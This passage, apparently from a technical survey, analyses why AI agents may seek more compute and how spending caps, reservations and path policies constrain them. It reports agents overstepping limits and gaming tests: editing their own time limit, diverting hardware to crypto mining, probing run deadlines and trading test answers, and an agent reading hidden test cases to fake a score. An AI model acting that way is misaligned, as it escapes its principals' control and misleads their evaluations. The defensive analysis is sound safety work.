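so 20 attempts give 87.8% and 40 give 98.5%. If the agent cares only about success, raising the cap from 20 to 40 is worth the difference of 10.7 percentage points. Raising it to 60 would add another 1.3 points, and raising it to 80 would add 0.2. The gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so an agent that optimises hard always has some reason to prefer a looser cap.

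Those are the values before the run starts. In 12.2% of runs all 20 attempts fail, and at that point another 20 would raise the agent's chance of success from zero to 87.8%. The agent therefore has the most reason to break the limit in runs that have gone badly. If success is worth 1 to the agent, a guaranteed penalty of 0.2 for exceeding the limit would outweigh the 0.107 it expects to gain at the start, but not the 0.878 it expects to gain after 20 failures.

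The agent could also do better within its limit. Omohundro argues that rational systems have a reason to use their existing resources more efficiently, for instance by improving their algorithms. If this agent raised its success rate per attempt from 10% to 19%, 20 attempts would give it the same 98.5% chance of at least one success that 40 give it now. Even an agent with a motive to get more compute may find it easier to improve its method.

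An agent satisfied with a 95% chance of success needs 29 attempts, which give it a 95.3% chance, and has no reason to seek more. But if it is capped at 20 attempts, it falls short of its target and has a reason to seek nine more. For the agent to be satisfied with 20, its principal would have to set the target no higher than 87.8%.

### Checking without end

Bostrom points out that even an agent with a very limited goal might seek unlimited resources. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips can make them, then use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It can then keep running more batches of tests. Each batch is worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

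The same can happen after a successful attempt in the example. Suppose one in twenty apparent successes is false, and each check exposes 90% of the remaining false ones without rejecting any real ones. The first check has a 4.5% chance of exposing an error. If the attempt keeps passing, the chance falls to about 0.5% on the second check and 0.05% on the third. If checks carry no penalty, the agent has a reason to run all three and keep going. If success is worth 1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.01, it should stop after one check.

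Bostrom's point therefore holds only if acquiring resources has no relevant cost to the agent, a condition he states himself. It also concerns an agent that decides for itself to continue, whereas GPT-6 Astra rechecked its work in the AgentTime tests after researchers had told it to fill the time.

### Task goals

One way to remove an agent's motive to seek more compute is to give it a goal it can finish. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea on the reference site Arbital. *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort.

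Many goals that look like tasks fail this definition. In Arbital's example, a magic broomstick has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The goal has limits in space and time, and the broomstick can easily reach maximum utility. But if it maximises expected utility, it will keep pouring until the deadline, even though this causes a flood. Its cameras might be faulty, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, and another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that it is full.

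Arbital's solution is to apply the threshold to expected utility. If the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can choose a reasonably reliable plan, carry it out and stop. This is the agent in the worked example for which 29 attempts are enough. The same threshold would also stop the endless checking, because the agent would accept a small chance that it had not actually succeeded.

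Every subprocess has to be a task as well. Arbital's example of a failure is a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. Similarly, an agent content with 29 attempts might tell a helper agent to make the tests run as fast as possible. That goal has no finishing point, so the helper has a reason to keep getting more machines. A language-model agent may write many instructions to helpers during a run, and a bounded goal for the agent itself doesn't guarantee that all of those instructions are bounded.

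### Mild optimisation and satisficers

An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold, called a satisficer, can still use more compute than it needs. A plan with 400 attempts also gives at least a 95% chance of success, so the satisficer may choose it if the cap allows. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the property that a satisficer lacks. A mild optimiser that has to paint one car pink paints it and stops, because it has no tendency to pursue ever smaller improvements. In the worked example, it would stop at around 29 attempts even if 400 were available.

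There is no generally accepted way to specify this property, and satisficing doesn't guarantee that it lasts. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer has a reason to turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would expect to do at least as well by the same utility function. Becoming one would therefore often pass the satisficer's own test. Arbital extends the point to helpers, since a satisficer may find building a maximiser just as acceptable as building another satisficer.

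How likely this is depends on whether the agent can reach its target within its cap. With 29 attempts, it can reach 95% through ordinary work and has no special reason to create a maximiser. With 20, ordinary work gives it only an 87.8% chance of success. The only plan that reaches 95% might be to hand the problem to a helper told to succeed by any means, and that helper would have a strong reason to seek more attempts. Setting a target that the agent can't reach within its budget therefore restores much of the motive that satisficing was meant to remove.

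Mild optimisation also lowers performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains the intuition that limiting optimisation can discourage cheating, because an agent usually has to search harder to find a way to cheat than to find the intended behaviour. But the paper predicts that a general limit would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and lower performance too much to be worthwhile. In the worked example, an agent that stops at 29 attempts loses only about 3 percentage points compared with one that makes 40. On an open research problem where the first good result comes after hundreds of failures, an agent that settles for something adequate may never reach that result.

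*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents with no utility function at all, on the grounds that even mild optimisers usually still rely on some approximate measure of what people want.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise form of mild optimisation in 2015. She started from the premise that a utility function may leave out things the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A task's score may also leave out a compute limit.

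Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, begins with a base distribution $P$, which gives each possible plan a probability. The base might describe the plans that careful human engineers would choose. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks a plan at random from that part. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a definition that also handles ties. Let $u(a)$ be the expected utility of plan $a$, and let $M_q$ be the lowest value for which plans with higher utility have a total probability of at most $q$. The quantilizer then chooses plan $a$ with probability

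$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(a)}{q} & \text{if } u(a) > M_q, \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q - P(u > M_q)}{P(u = M_q)} & \text{if } u(a) = M_q, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } u(a) < M_q. \end{cases}$$

The middle line divides whatever probability is left among the plans tied at the threshold.

No plan therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one in a thousand of the engineers' plans involves changing the limit of 20 attempts. A maximiser that could choose such a plan always would, because it raises the chance of success from 87.8% to 98.5%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would choose one at most 1% of the time, even if all of those plans ranked near the top.

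However, a 1% chance of a violation per run amounts to a 63% chance of at least one over 100 runs. The guarantee also applies only to complete plans. If the agent quantilizes each of 20 steps separately, the factors multiply, and the limit on the probability of a bad sequence rises from 10 times its base probability to $10^{20}$ times, which is too high to be useful.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten one, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For a language-model agent, the obvious source is the model's own output. If 5% of the plans it writes involve changing the limit, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may choose such a plan up to half the time.

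Another weakness, according to Arbital, is that a quantilizer may miss very good results if the base distribution makes them very improbable. A designer could lower $q$ to let the agent search harder, but this weakens the guarantee by the same factor. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* also analyses quantilizers as part of its argument that a tendency to seek power isn't limited to perfect maximisers. Quantilizers are also difficult to build. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, an advocate of a related proposal, risk-averse AI, said that training one is an open problem.

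### Neutrality about the length of a run

To stop agents from resisting shutdown, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed changing their preferences instead of how hard they optimise. His agents have preferences between possible histories of the same length, but not between histories of different lengths. Under further assumptions, such an agent tries to do well at each length and won't give anything up to make a longer run more likely.

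Suppose the length of a run is the number of attempts, and the agent can use one of its 20 attempts to get the cap raised to 40. The principal might also raise the cap anyway, though the chance is small, so both lengths are possible whatever the agent does. An ordinary maximiser would make the trade, because its chance of success would rise from 87.8% to 98.4%. A neutral agent compares runs of equal length. Losing one attempt lowers its chance from 87.8% to 86.5% in a run of 20, and from 98.5% to 98.4% in a run of 40. The trade makes the agent worse off at both lengths, so it keeps working on the problem.

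An agent that is neutral about how long it runs has one less reason to break its compute limit, but if raising the limit uses up nothing, it has no preference either way and might still do it. It also still wants more compute within a run of the same length. If designers measure length in hours, for example, the agent has a reason to start ten helpers that work in parallel. To remove that reason, designers would need to count every kind of compute towards length, which is much harder than counting hours.

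Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to vary the length of their runs while still doing well within each run. Their method reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. A language-model agent with a network connection has many more ways to affect its own run, so success in a grid world is only a first step.

A related approach makes later gains irrelevant to the agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent cares only about its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Since the agent can't affect the outside world until then, acquiring servers elsewhere could never improve its reward. They present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. However,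 their algorithm would need far too much computation to run, and a coding agent that needs internet access couldn't work in such a room.

Developers can use a weaker version of this idea in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends myopic training, which never updates the model on outcomes beyond a short horizon. Changing a limit typically helps only later, when the extra attempts succeed. Under myopic training, that later success wouldn't reinforce the change, and an overseer who rates each step could also give the change a low rating. The method would be less effective against a change that helps on the very next step, because that benefit falls within the horizon.

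### A price in the goal or a cap outside it

A designer can build a penalty for compute use into the agent's goal, which can reduce the agent's incentive to seek more but doesn't set a maximum. Alternatively, the designer can leave the goal unchanged and impose a cap from outside. The cap limits total compute, but after 20 failures the agent in the example would still gain from another 20 attempts, so the cap works only if the agent can't get around it.

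In the example so far, charging the agent for each attempt is a surprisingly poor way to limit its compute. Each attempt has a known 10% chance of success, so if success is worth 1, the next attempt is worth 0.1, however many have failed. The agent shouldn't start if the price is above 0.1. At any price below that, it should continue until it succeeds, which takes ten attempts on average.

When failures are informative, a price per attempt can make the agent stop without an outside limit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem has no solution, and otherwise each attempt succeeds 10% of the time as before. Each failure then makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. At a price of 0.02 per attempt, the agent should give up after 14 failures, and at a price of 0.01 it should give up after 21.

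The price also removes nearly all of the agent's motive to raise the cap. Without a price, raising the cap from 20 to 40 attempts would increase this agent's chance of success by 5.3 percentage points. At a price of 0.01, the agent would make at most one of the extra attempts, and its expected net gain would be less than 0.0005. If the price matches what the principal pays, the agent wants more compute only when the principal would also benefit from it.

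Putting a price on compute discourages an agent from seeking more only if the price covers all the compute it could use. An agent that treats tokens on its principal's account as costly has no reason to economise on a machine that somebody else pays for. Pricing only the principal's tokens could even make that machine more attractive. The agent also has to learn the price in training, and an agent that has learned to write shorter answers hasn't necessarily learned to economise on every resource.

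A third possibility is for the agent to treat the cap as a rule it shouldn't break. Unlike a penalty for each attempt, a rule would exclude a twenty-first attempt however much it might raise the chance of success, even though the temptation is greatest after 20 failures. But the rule covers only what the agent counts as an attempt, and the principal still has to rely on training to make the agent follow it. A principal can combine a penalty or a rule with an enforced cap, so that the agent has little reason to test the cap and the cap still holds if the training has failed.

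### What the reported cases show

The fact that an agent exceeded a limit doesn't show why it did. An experimenter could test for a motive by stopping agents after 20 failures and truthfully telling half of them that no further attempt would count. If the agents tampered with the limit only when more attempts could help, the result would fit the instrumental argument. If they tampered equally often in both groups, a habit or a misunderstanding would be a better explanation. None of the reports below describes such a comparison.

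In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported on its AI Scientist, a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. This shows that a system with access to its own limit may change it when the limit gets in the way, but not that the system sought compute in general. Its job was to edit code until experiments ran, and changing one number may have been the shortest fix.

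*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes how researchers built Alibaba's ROME agent, reports a more serious case. During training, the agent diverted some of the processors it was given to mining cryptocurrency, which its instructions hadn't asked for and its tasks didn't require. The researchers traced suspicious network traffic to episodes in which the agent was running code, so they had good evidence that its actions were responsible.

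The evidence about the agent's motive is much weaker. If the instrumental argument is right, an agent will acquire compute to do its task better, but this agent took compute away from its own training. Mining could have paid for more resources, but the account describes no such plan. The researchers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which describes the circumstances but doesn't explain why the agent chose mining. The case does show that an agent can use its principal's hardware for an unauthorised purpose even when no limit is in its way.

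Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents that appear to have come from internal OpenAI runs. The agents tried to find out when their runs would end and used public wikis to share information between runs. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents used one abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

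The agents evidently thought it worth finding out when the run would end, but that doesn't mean they wanted to postpone it. An agent that accepts a deadline can still plan better if it knows when the deadline is, as Russell and Subramanian's example of the three procedures shows. Trading answers is a clearer breach of the test's purpose, but it is also evidence against a demand for more compute, because an agent that can copy an answer needs less computation to finish in the time it has.

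## Limits on how much an agent may spend

A cap set outside the agent can hold even when the agent misjudges its needs or has a reason to exceed its budget. But someone has to define the cap exactly, and the harness has to block any step that would exceed it. Counting usage is the hardest part, because the harness often receives the usage figure for a model call only after the call has ended.

### A contract for one run

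*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lists what a principal should settle before a run starts. It opens with a case from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The proposed contract has seven parts, $C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$. The table applies the contract to an agent that has to speed up a slow program.

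| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $I$, input | What the agent receives | The program and its test data |
| $O$, output | The format and minimum quality of the result | A version that compiles and gives the same answers |
| $S$, skills | The tools the agent may use | An editor and a test runner, but no web access |
| $R$, resources | A maximum for each resource | 2 million tokens and 100 scored submissions |
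| $T$, time | The start and the maximum duration | Eight hours from the start |
| $\Phi$, success criteria | Weighted conditions that fulfil the contract | The new version runs at least twice as fast |
| $\Psi$, termination | Events that end the run regardless of success | A resource runs out, or the user cancels |

An active contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (a resource ran out), expired (the time ran out) or terminated (someone cancelled it). The rules conflict because an agent may use its whole budget, but doing so also counts as a violation. If the limit is 100 submissions, an operator can avoid the conflict by refusing the 101st instead of penalising the 100th.

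Ye and Tan enforce the contract in two layers. In the soft layer, the harness shows the agent its remaining budget. In the hard layer, a monitor outside the agent adds up the agent's resource use after each action and halts the run when any total reaches its limit.

Their experiments provide less evidence about hard limits than the headline results suggest. In one, a pair of agents wrote and tested code for 70 programming problems. Under a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision per problem, and saw running totals. Without one, it had up to six rounds, no token limit and no totals. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13), though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The average run under contract used only 7% of its token cap, so most of the saving probably came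 from the round limit and the information about the budget. A few very long runs also inflated the average without a contract (standard deviation about 73,000 tokens).

In another experiment, a model solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with medium reasoning effort and a 90-second limit. Ye and Tan treat this as a trade-off between resources and quality, but the time limit may have mattered more than the reasoning. The model ran out of time on 13 puzzles in the fast setting and 5 in the slow one. If timeouts count as failures, the eight fewer timeouts account for all eight extra puzzles it solved.

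In a smaller test on 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with quality thresholds and iteration limits used 23% fewer tokens with no significant loss of quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

To stop an agent from getting extra compute by starting more helpers, Ye and Tan use a conservation law. If agent $j$ uses $c_j$ of some resource and the whole system has a budget of $B$, then

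$$\sum_j c_j \le B.$$

To apply the law, the system first sets aside a reserve, typically 10% to 15%. It then divides the rest among the agents either equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each agent's work, or according to what the agents request, up to a maximum.

Suppose a researcher, an analyst and a writer share 100,000 tokens. With a reserve of 10,000 and weights of 3, 2 and 1, the agents get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the researcher finishes after using 25,000, its unused 20,000 go to the reserve, which then holds 30,000 for any agent that runs short.

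An agent that delegates work also uses compute itself. Ye and Tan's rule for subcontracts requires only that the helpers' budgets add up to no more than the parent's. An agent with 100,000 tokens could therefore give them all to helpers, use another 15,000 to read the results and still obey the rule. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) prevents this by making each agent's budget cover its own direct use as well as its helpers' budgets. The paper proves that, under this condition and some assumptions about accounting, total use can't exceed the top agent's budget, even if agents retry or change their plans. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, instead counts whatever a helper uses against the helper, its parent and every agent further up the chain.

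Ye and Tan tested their conservation law on three agents that researched 50 topics with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. The agents' allocations never exceeded the total, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

### How a capped run overshoots

Ye and Tan acknowledge that their contracts can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget, because the monitor gets a call's token count only when the call returns and can then block only the next call.

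Suppose an agent has a cap of 100,000 output tokens and has used 95,000, and each call can produce up to 32,000. A harness that checks the total after each call will allow another, because 95,000 is below the cap, and the total can reach 127,000. If ten helpers request a call at the same moment, the harness will check each request against the same total of 95,000 and allow all ten. The total can then reach 415,000, more than four times the cap.

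*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of budget overruns from open-source agent projects. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. Khan also gave six systems a task that provoked repeated retries, with a cap of 2 cents. The three systems that limited steps or turns and the two that checked spending after each call exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Khan's own system, which reserved money before each call, never exceeded it. The 30 runs were almost identical, so they count for little more than one observation per system, but Khan's system also stayed within its cap in 160 other runs that varied more.

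### Reserving before each call

A harness that reserves compute sets aside the most that a call could use before sending it. Let $S$ be the amount already spent, $P$ the amount reserved for calls in progress, and $q$ the maximum for the new call. The harness admits the call only if

$$S + P + q \le B.$$

When the call ends, the harness records what it used and releases the rest of the reservation.

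In the example, 95,000 plus 32,000 exceeds the cap, so the harness refuses the call, regardless of how many helpers are making requests. It does this even if the call would have used only 3,000 tokens. An agent that makes one call at a time could finish with almost 32,000 tokens unused, which is nearly a third of this cap but only 1.6% of a 2-million-token cap. Reservation wastes little when the budget is large compared with a single call.

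A harness can also lower the call's maximum to what remains in the budget, here 5,000 tokens, but the model may then run out of tokens before it answers. TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft, has a policy that lowers the maximum this way.

The budget check and the reservation have to happen as one operation. *Agent libOS* also has a preliminary check that rejects calls too large for the budget but sets nothing aside. On its own, this check wouldn't stop ten helpers from all being approved based on the same reading of the remaining budget.

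Khan showed this with three helpers that shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call was estimated to cost 31 units but actually cost 23. When the helpers only checked the total, all three went ahead in every trial and spent 69 units. When a lock made them check and reserve one at a time, they never exceeded the cap, but only one could make its call, because two reservations would have come to 62. Two calls would actually have cost only 46. After the first call finished, 37 units remained, which was enough to reserve a second. A harness can therefore use more of the budget if it makes helpers wait for current calls to settle instead of refusing them outright.

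Better estimates also reduce the waste. Khan's default method reserves about four to six times what calls actually cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Khan also warns that, for some reasoning models, providers bill for hidden thinking that the output limit doesn't cover. OpenAI's and Anthropic's response limits do cover it, but operators using other providers should check before relying on a reservation.

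A harness can also release a reservation too early. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the controller assumes it failed and gives A's allowance to B, which makes another payment. A's payment then goes through, and the workers have made three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang propose counting an uncertain call against the budget until there is reliable evidence of whether it went through. If that evidence never arrives, the allowance is lost. Their rule held in simulated crashes and delays, but they haven't tested it in a working business.

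Some providers already reserve tokens. Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud company AWS sells access to models, deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output from a customer's quota when a request starts and returns the unused part when it ends, according to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes another control that counts output as the model writes it and stops the model mid-response if the quota runs out. These quotas apply per minute or per day, not per task, but a provider could use the same mechanism for a task budget. The overshoot that Ye and Tan describe is therefore a limitation of current services and is not inherent to language models.

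### Where to keep the count

A spending cap doesn't work if the agent can edit it, as Sakana's AI Scientist tried to do with its time limit. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends placing cost controls outside the agent's control loop, at a gateway that its requests must pass through. The gateway should check the budget before each call, so that manipulating the agent's prompt doesn't remove the limit. AWS gives no test results and recommends its own products for most of the steps, but the reasoning applies equally to a gateway that an operator builds.

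AWS also advises setting separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. A limit per cycle can catch a single runaway loop, while a daily limit can catch overspending across many tasks that each stay within budget.

Microsoft, another vendor with a product to promote, argues that operators should count spending by run. A typical gateway counts spending by access key or team and treats each model call as a separate request, so it may allow hundreds of cheap calls that add up to one expensive run. In TokenOps, every call is labelled with the run it belongs to, even when it comes from a helper on another machine.

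Microsoft's engineers found that a joint spending cap can fail when each agent keeps its own count. In an early version of their system, a research agent and a summarising agent had the same run identity and a joint cap of $2. Each counted only its own spending, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The engineers fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger.

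Even with a shared ledger, agents on different machines could act on outdated information, because TokenOps by default reads a local copy before each call and updates the shared ledger afterwards. A strict check of the shared ledger prevents this, but every call then has to wait for a reply over the network.

In Microsoft's own tests, the average spend per run fell from 6.8 cents with no cost control to 1.4 cents with TokenOps, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 of 27 to 26 of 27. Neither figure measures whether the agents' answers were correct.

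### What to count

No single unit covers everything that an agent can use.

| Unit | Most useful against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Long reasoning and growing histories | Differences in price between models, fees for tools, rented hardware |
| Model or tool calls | Repeated retries | A few very large calls |
| Steps | An agent that goes round in circles | Expensive steps, and steps that start many helpers |
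| Time | Runs that hang or wait | Heavy spending by many helpers at once |
| Money | Combined spending on models and tools | Unbilled use of the principal's own machines, charges that arrive late |
| Number of sub-agents | Uncontrolled delegation | How much each helper uses |

Step limits are a poor substitute for a spending limit. In Khan's tests across several providers, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap in systems that limited steps or turns. Helpers make the problem worse when each has its own step limit. Five helpers allowed 20 steps each, with one model call per step, can make 100 calls in total without any helper exceeding its limit.

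Token limits have a similar weakness when an agent can choose its model. Mint reports an estimate that Anthropic's Sonnet can in some cases cost a twentieth as much as its Opus, so the same token budget could produce very different bills. AWS recommends a separate cap on tool calls, because each call may add an outside fee to the cost of the tokens needed to process its result. An operator who mainly wants to control the bill should therefore cap the amount of money spent, and add a time limit to stop runs that hang and a limit on helpers to contain sudden bursts.

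### What happens at the limit

Stopping the run gives the firmest control over spending, but it preserves only the work the harness has saved. In the run to speed up a program, the principal keeps the best scored version and loses any edits the agent hasn't submitted. Stopping an agent also doesn't take back a payment or message it has already sent. TokenOps blocks all further calls from a halted run until an operator resumes it, so the work can continue later if the harness has kept the agent's files and history.

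Slowing an agent down preserves its work but doesn't limit its total spending. If the two agents that ran up the $47,000 bill had worked at a tenth of the speed, they would still have spent about $4,700 in the same eleven days. AWS recommends slowing agents down when overall use stays high for a sustained period, and stopping individual runs that are out of control.

A warning gives the agent a chance to finish what it is doing and return a usable result. TokenOps intervenes at about 80% of the budget by switching to a cheaper model and telling the agent to answer from what it already has. The harness enforces the switch, but the agent may ignore the instruction. The warning must also leave enough budget for the agent to act on it. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, a warning at 80% leaves 20,000, so a harness that reserves 32,000 for each call would refuse the next one.

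The agent can also pause and ask for an extension, so that the principal can look at the results so far and decide whether more work is worthwhile. While it waits, the harness has to save the agent's state, and any rented machines may keep adding to the bill. If the principal approves every request without looking, the cap no longer limits spending. Companies have also started to cap spending by employees rather than by agents. Uber's cap is $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, according to Mint, and Apple's is $200 a day for engineers, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*.

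### Inputs designed to exhaust the budget

An outsider who controls something the agent reads, such as the output of a web service, can make the agent waste compute, for example by returning far more text than the task needs. Because the harness resends the history with every call, a 10,000-token result adds 500,000 input tokens over the next 50 calls. A spending cap limits the bill, but the outsider can still make the task fail by using up the budget.

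*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed cap can also harm legitimate work. In the paper's first tests, no legitimate session cost more than 2.5 cents. But on a separate set of 24 legitimate workflows, an agent with a 10-cent cap completed only 13. It completed 22 when its budget instead let it spend more when there was evidence of progress.

Deleting old tool results also reduces the cost, but the agent may need them. Of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 2 when the harness deleted those results and 10 or 11 when it compressed them.

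Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built a more elaborate defence for agents that do routine work such as customer service. A trusted program outside the agent divides each task into subtasks and fixes the order in which the agent may do them. It controls spending as follows:

1. **Set the budget.** Each subtask gets one token budget, based on what nearly all normal runs needed plus a 2% margin. The agent can't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.
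2. **Reserve and settle.** A gateway reserves the maximum for every model call, records the actual use afterwards and returns the difference.
3. **Check the result.** The program confirms in the business's own records that a subtask is complete, and doesn't rely on the agent's claim.
4. **Allow limited recovery.** If an agent runs out of budget or gets stuck, it may continue from a separate pool that holds 10% of the total. The whole run gets at most three recovery attempts, and nothing refills the pool.

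Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 tasks with two models. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no token budgets. Without an attack, the defence had little overall effect. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks and the defence raised token use by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. But with Qwen, success on retail tasks fell by 5 percentage points, and telecom tasks used 9% more tokens.

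Under attack, the benefit varied widely. The table gives the results for the Qwen model at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded text added to the history several times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

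The agent finished many more tasks with the recovery pool. Across all intensities, its success rates under the three attacks were 58%, 64% and 55% with the pool, and 21%, 23% and 31% without it. The runs used less than 40% of the pool on average, so a small, strictly limited extension saved many tasks that would otherwise have failed when the agent ran out of budget or got stuck.

Chen and colleagues didn't compare their system with a simple cap that reserves tokens before each call, so it isn't clear how much the rest of the design adds. They also fixed the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the defence. The system also requires the operator to know the subtasks beforehand and be able to verify each one. A company can look up whether an agent has issued a refund, but an agent working on an open research problem may not know its next subtask until it has finished the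 current one.

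## Limits on which steps an agent may take

A budget limits how much search and compute an agent uses, but not which steps it takes. In the run to speed up a program, the agent could use a few thousand tokens to read the scorer's hidden test cases, then submit a version that just returns the right answers to them. The program would be useless, but it would get an excellent score, and the agent would stay far below its limits of 2 million tokens and 100 submissions.

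Reading the hidden cases and submitting candidates can each be legitimate. An operator may let a maintenance agent read the cases to find out why a score looks wrong, and any agent that searches for a solution has to submit candidates. The problem arises when the same agent reads the cases and then submits. AgentDiscover keeps the cases out of the agent's reach by using a separate evaluator. An operator that can't do this needs a rule about the sequence of steps.

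### Four kinds of bound

| Bound | Example | What the harness must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted kinds of step | The agent may edit, test and submit code, but not install software | Nothing |
| Depth and branches | No version more than ten edits from the original, and at most five separate approaches | Which version each new one came from |
| Approval | A person must agree before the agent changes the test data | Who approved what, and when |
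| Forbidden sequence | No submission after reading the hidden cases | Whether the agent has read them |

Limits on depth and branches shape the search without anyone having to judge individual steps. For example, a depth limit could require the agent to go back to an earlier version or start a new approach after ten successive edits to one design. If the agent is limited to five approaches and uses all 100 submissions, each approach gets an average of at least 20. Such limits can allow more versions than the submission cap does. A tree with three new versions of each program and four levels of edits has room for 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 versions. These limits also bring back part of the fixed search procedure, because the designer has to guess how many successive edits a good solution will need.

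### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", describe all these bounds with one function. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is building a product of this kind. A program called the policy engine intercepts each step before the agent takes it, and evaluates every policy $j$:

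$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1].$$

The inputs are:

- $A$, the agent's identity, along with what the organisation has recorded about it, such as its purpose, owner and tools.
- $P_i$, the path so far, which lists the type, input and output of each completed step.
- $s^*$, the step that the agent proposes. The engine knows its type and input, but it has no output yet.
- $\Sigma$, information that the engine keeps about all the organisation's agents.

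The result is the probability that taking step $s^*$ would violate policy $j$. The policy for the hidden cases returns 1 if $s^*$ is a submission and $P_i$ includes reading the cases, and 0 otherwise. If one agent reads the cases and passes them to a helper that submits, neither agent's path contains both steps. The policy then has to use $\Sigma$, which can record that the helper received restricted material. Kaptein and colleagues do not settle exactly which facts should carry over when work passes from one agent to another.

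Ordinary access control is a simple case of this function because it depends only on who the agent is and what type of step it proposes. An instruction in the prompt is only a soft limit, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

### Combining the scores

The engine combines the policies' results into one score for the proposed step:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

Suppose the agent wants to download a code library. One policy puts the probability that the licence forbids this use at 0.05. Another puts the probability that the library contains a published solution to the task at 0.1, and a third puts the probability that the source is untrustworthy at 0.2. The combined score is

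$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.316.$$

Multiplying this way gives the probability of at least one violation only if the three violations are independent, an assumption Kaptein and colleagues don't state. If the licence and solution problems occurred only in libraries from untrustworthy sources, the true probability would be 0.2. If no library could have more than one of the problems, it would be 0.35. When two policies cover the same fault, the calculation counts it twice, so two scores of 0.2 combine to give 0.36 instead of 0.2.

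A large set of policies can also block steps that no single policy would block. For example, twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and advise operators to run new policies without enforcement first, to see how often the policies would have intervened.

Most practical policies avoid these difficulties because they return only 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 if any policy forbids the step and 0 if none does, whether or not the violations are independent. A score of 0.2 should mean that about one in five such steps is a violation. Checking this requires many past runs in which people have marked the violations, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that such data don't yet exist at the necessary scale. The scores in Kyvvu's system indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities.

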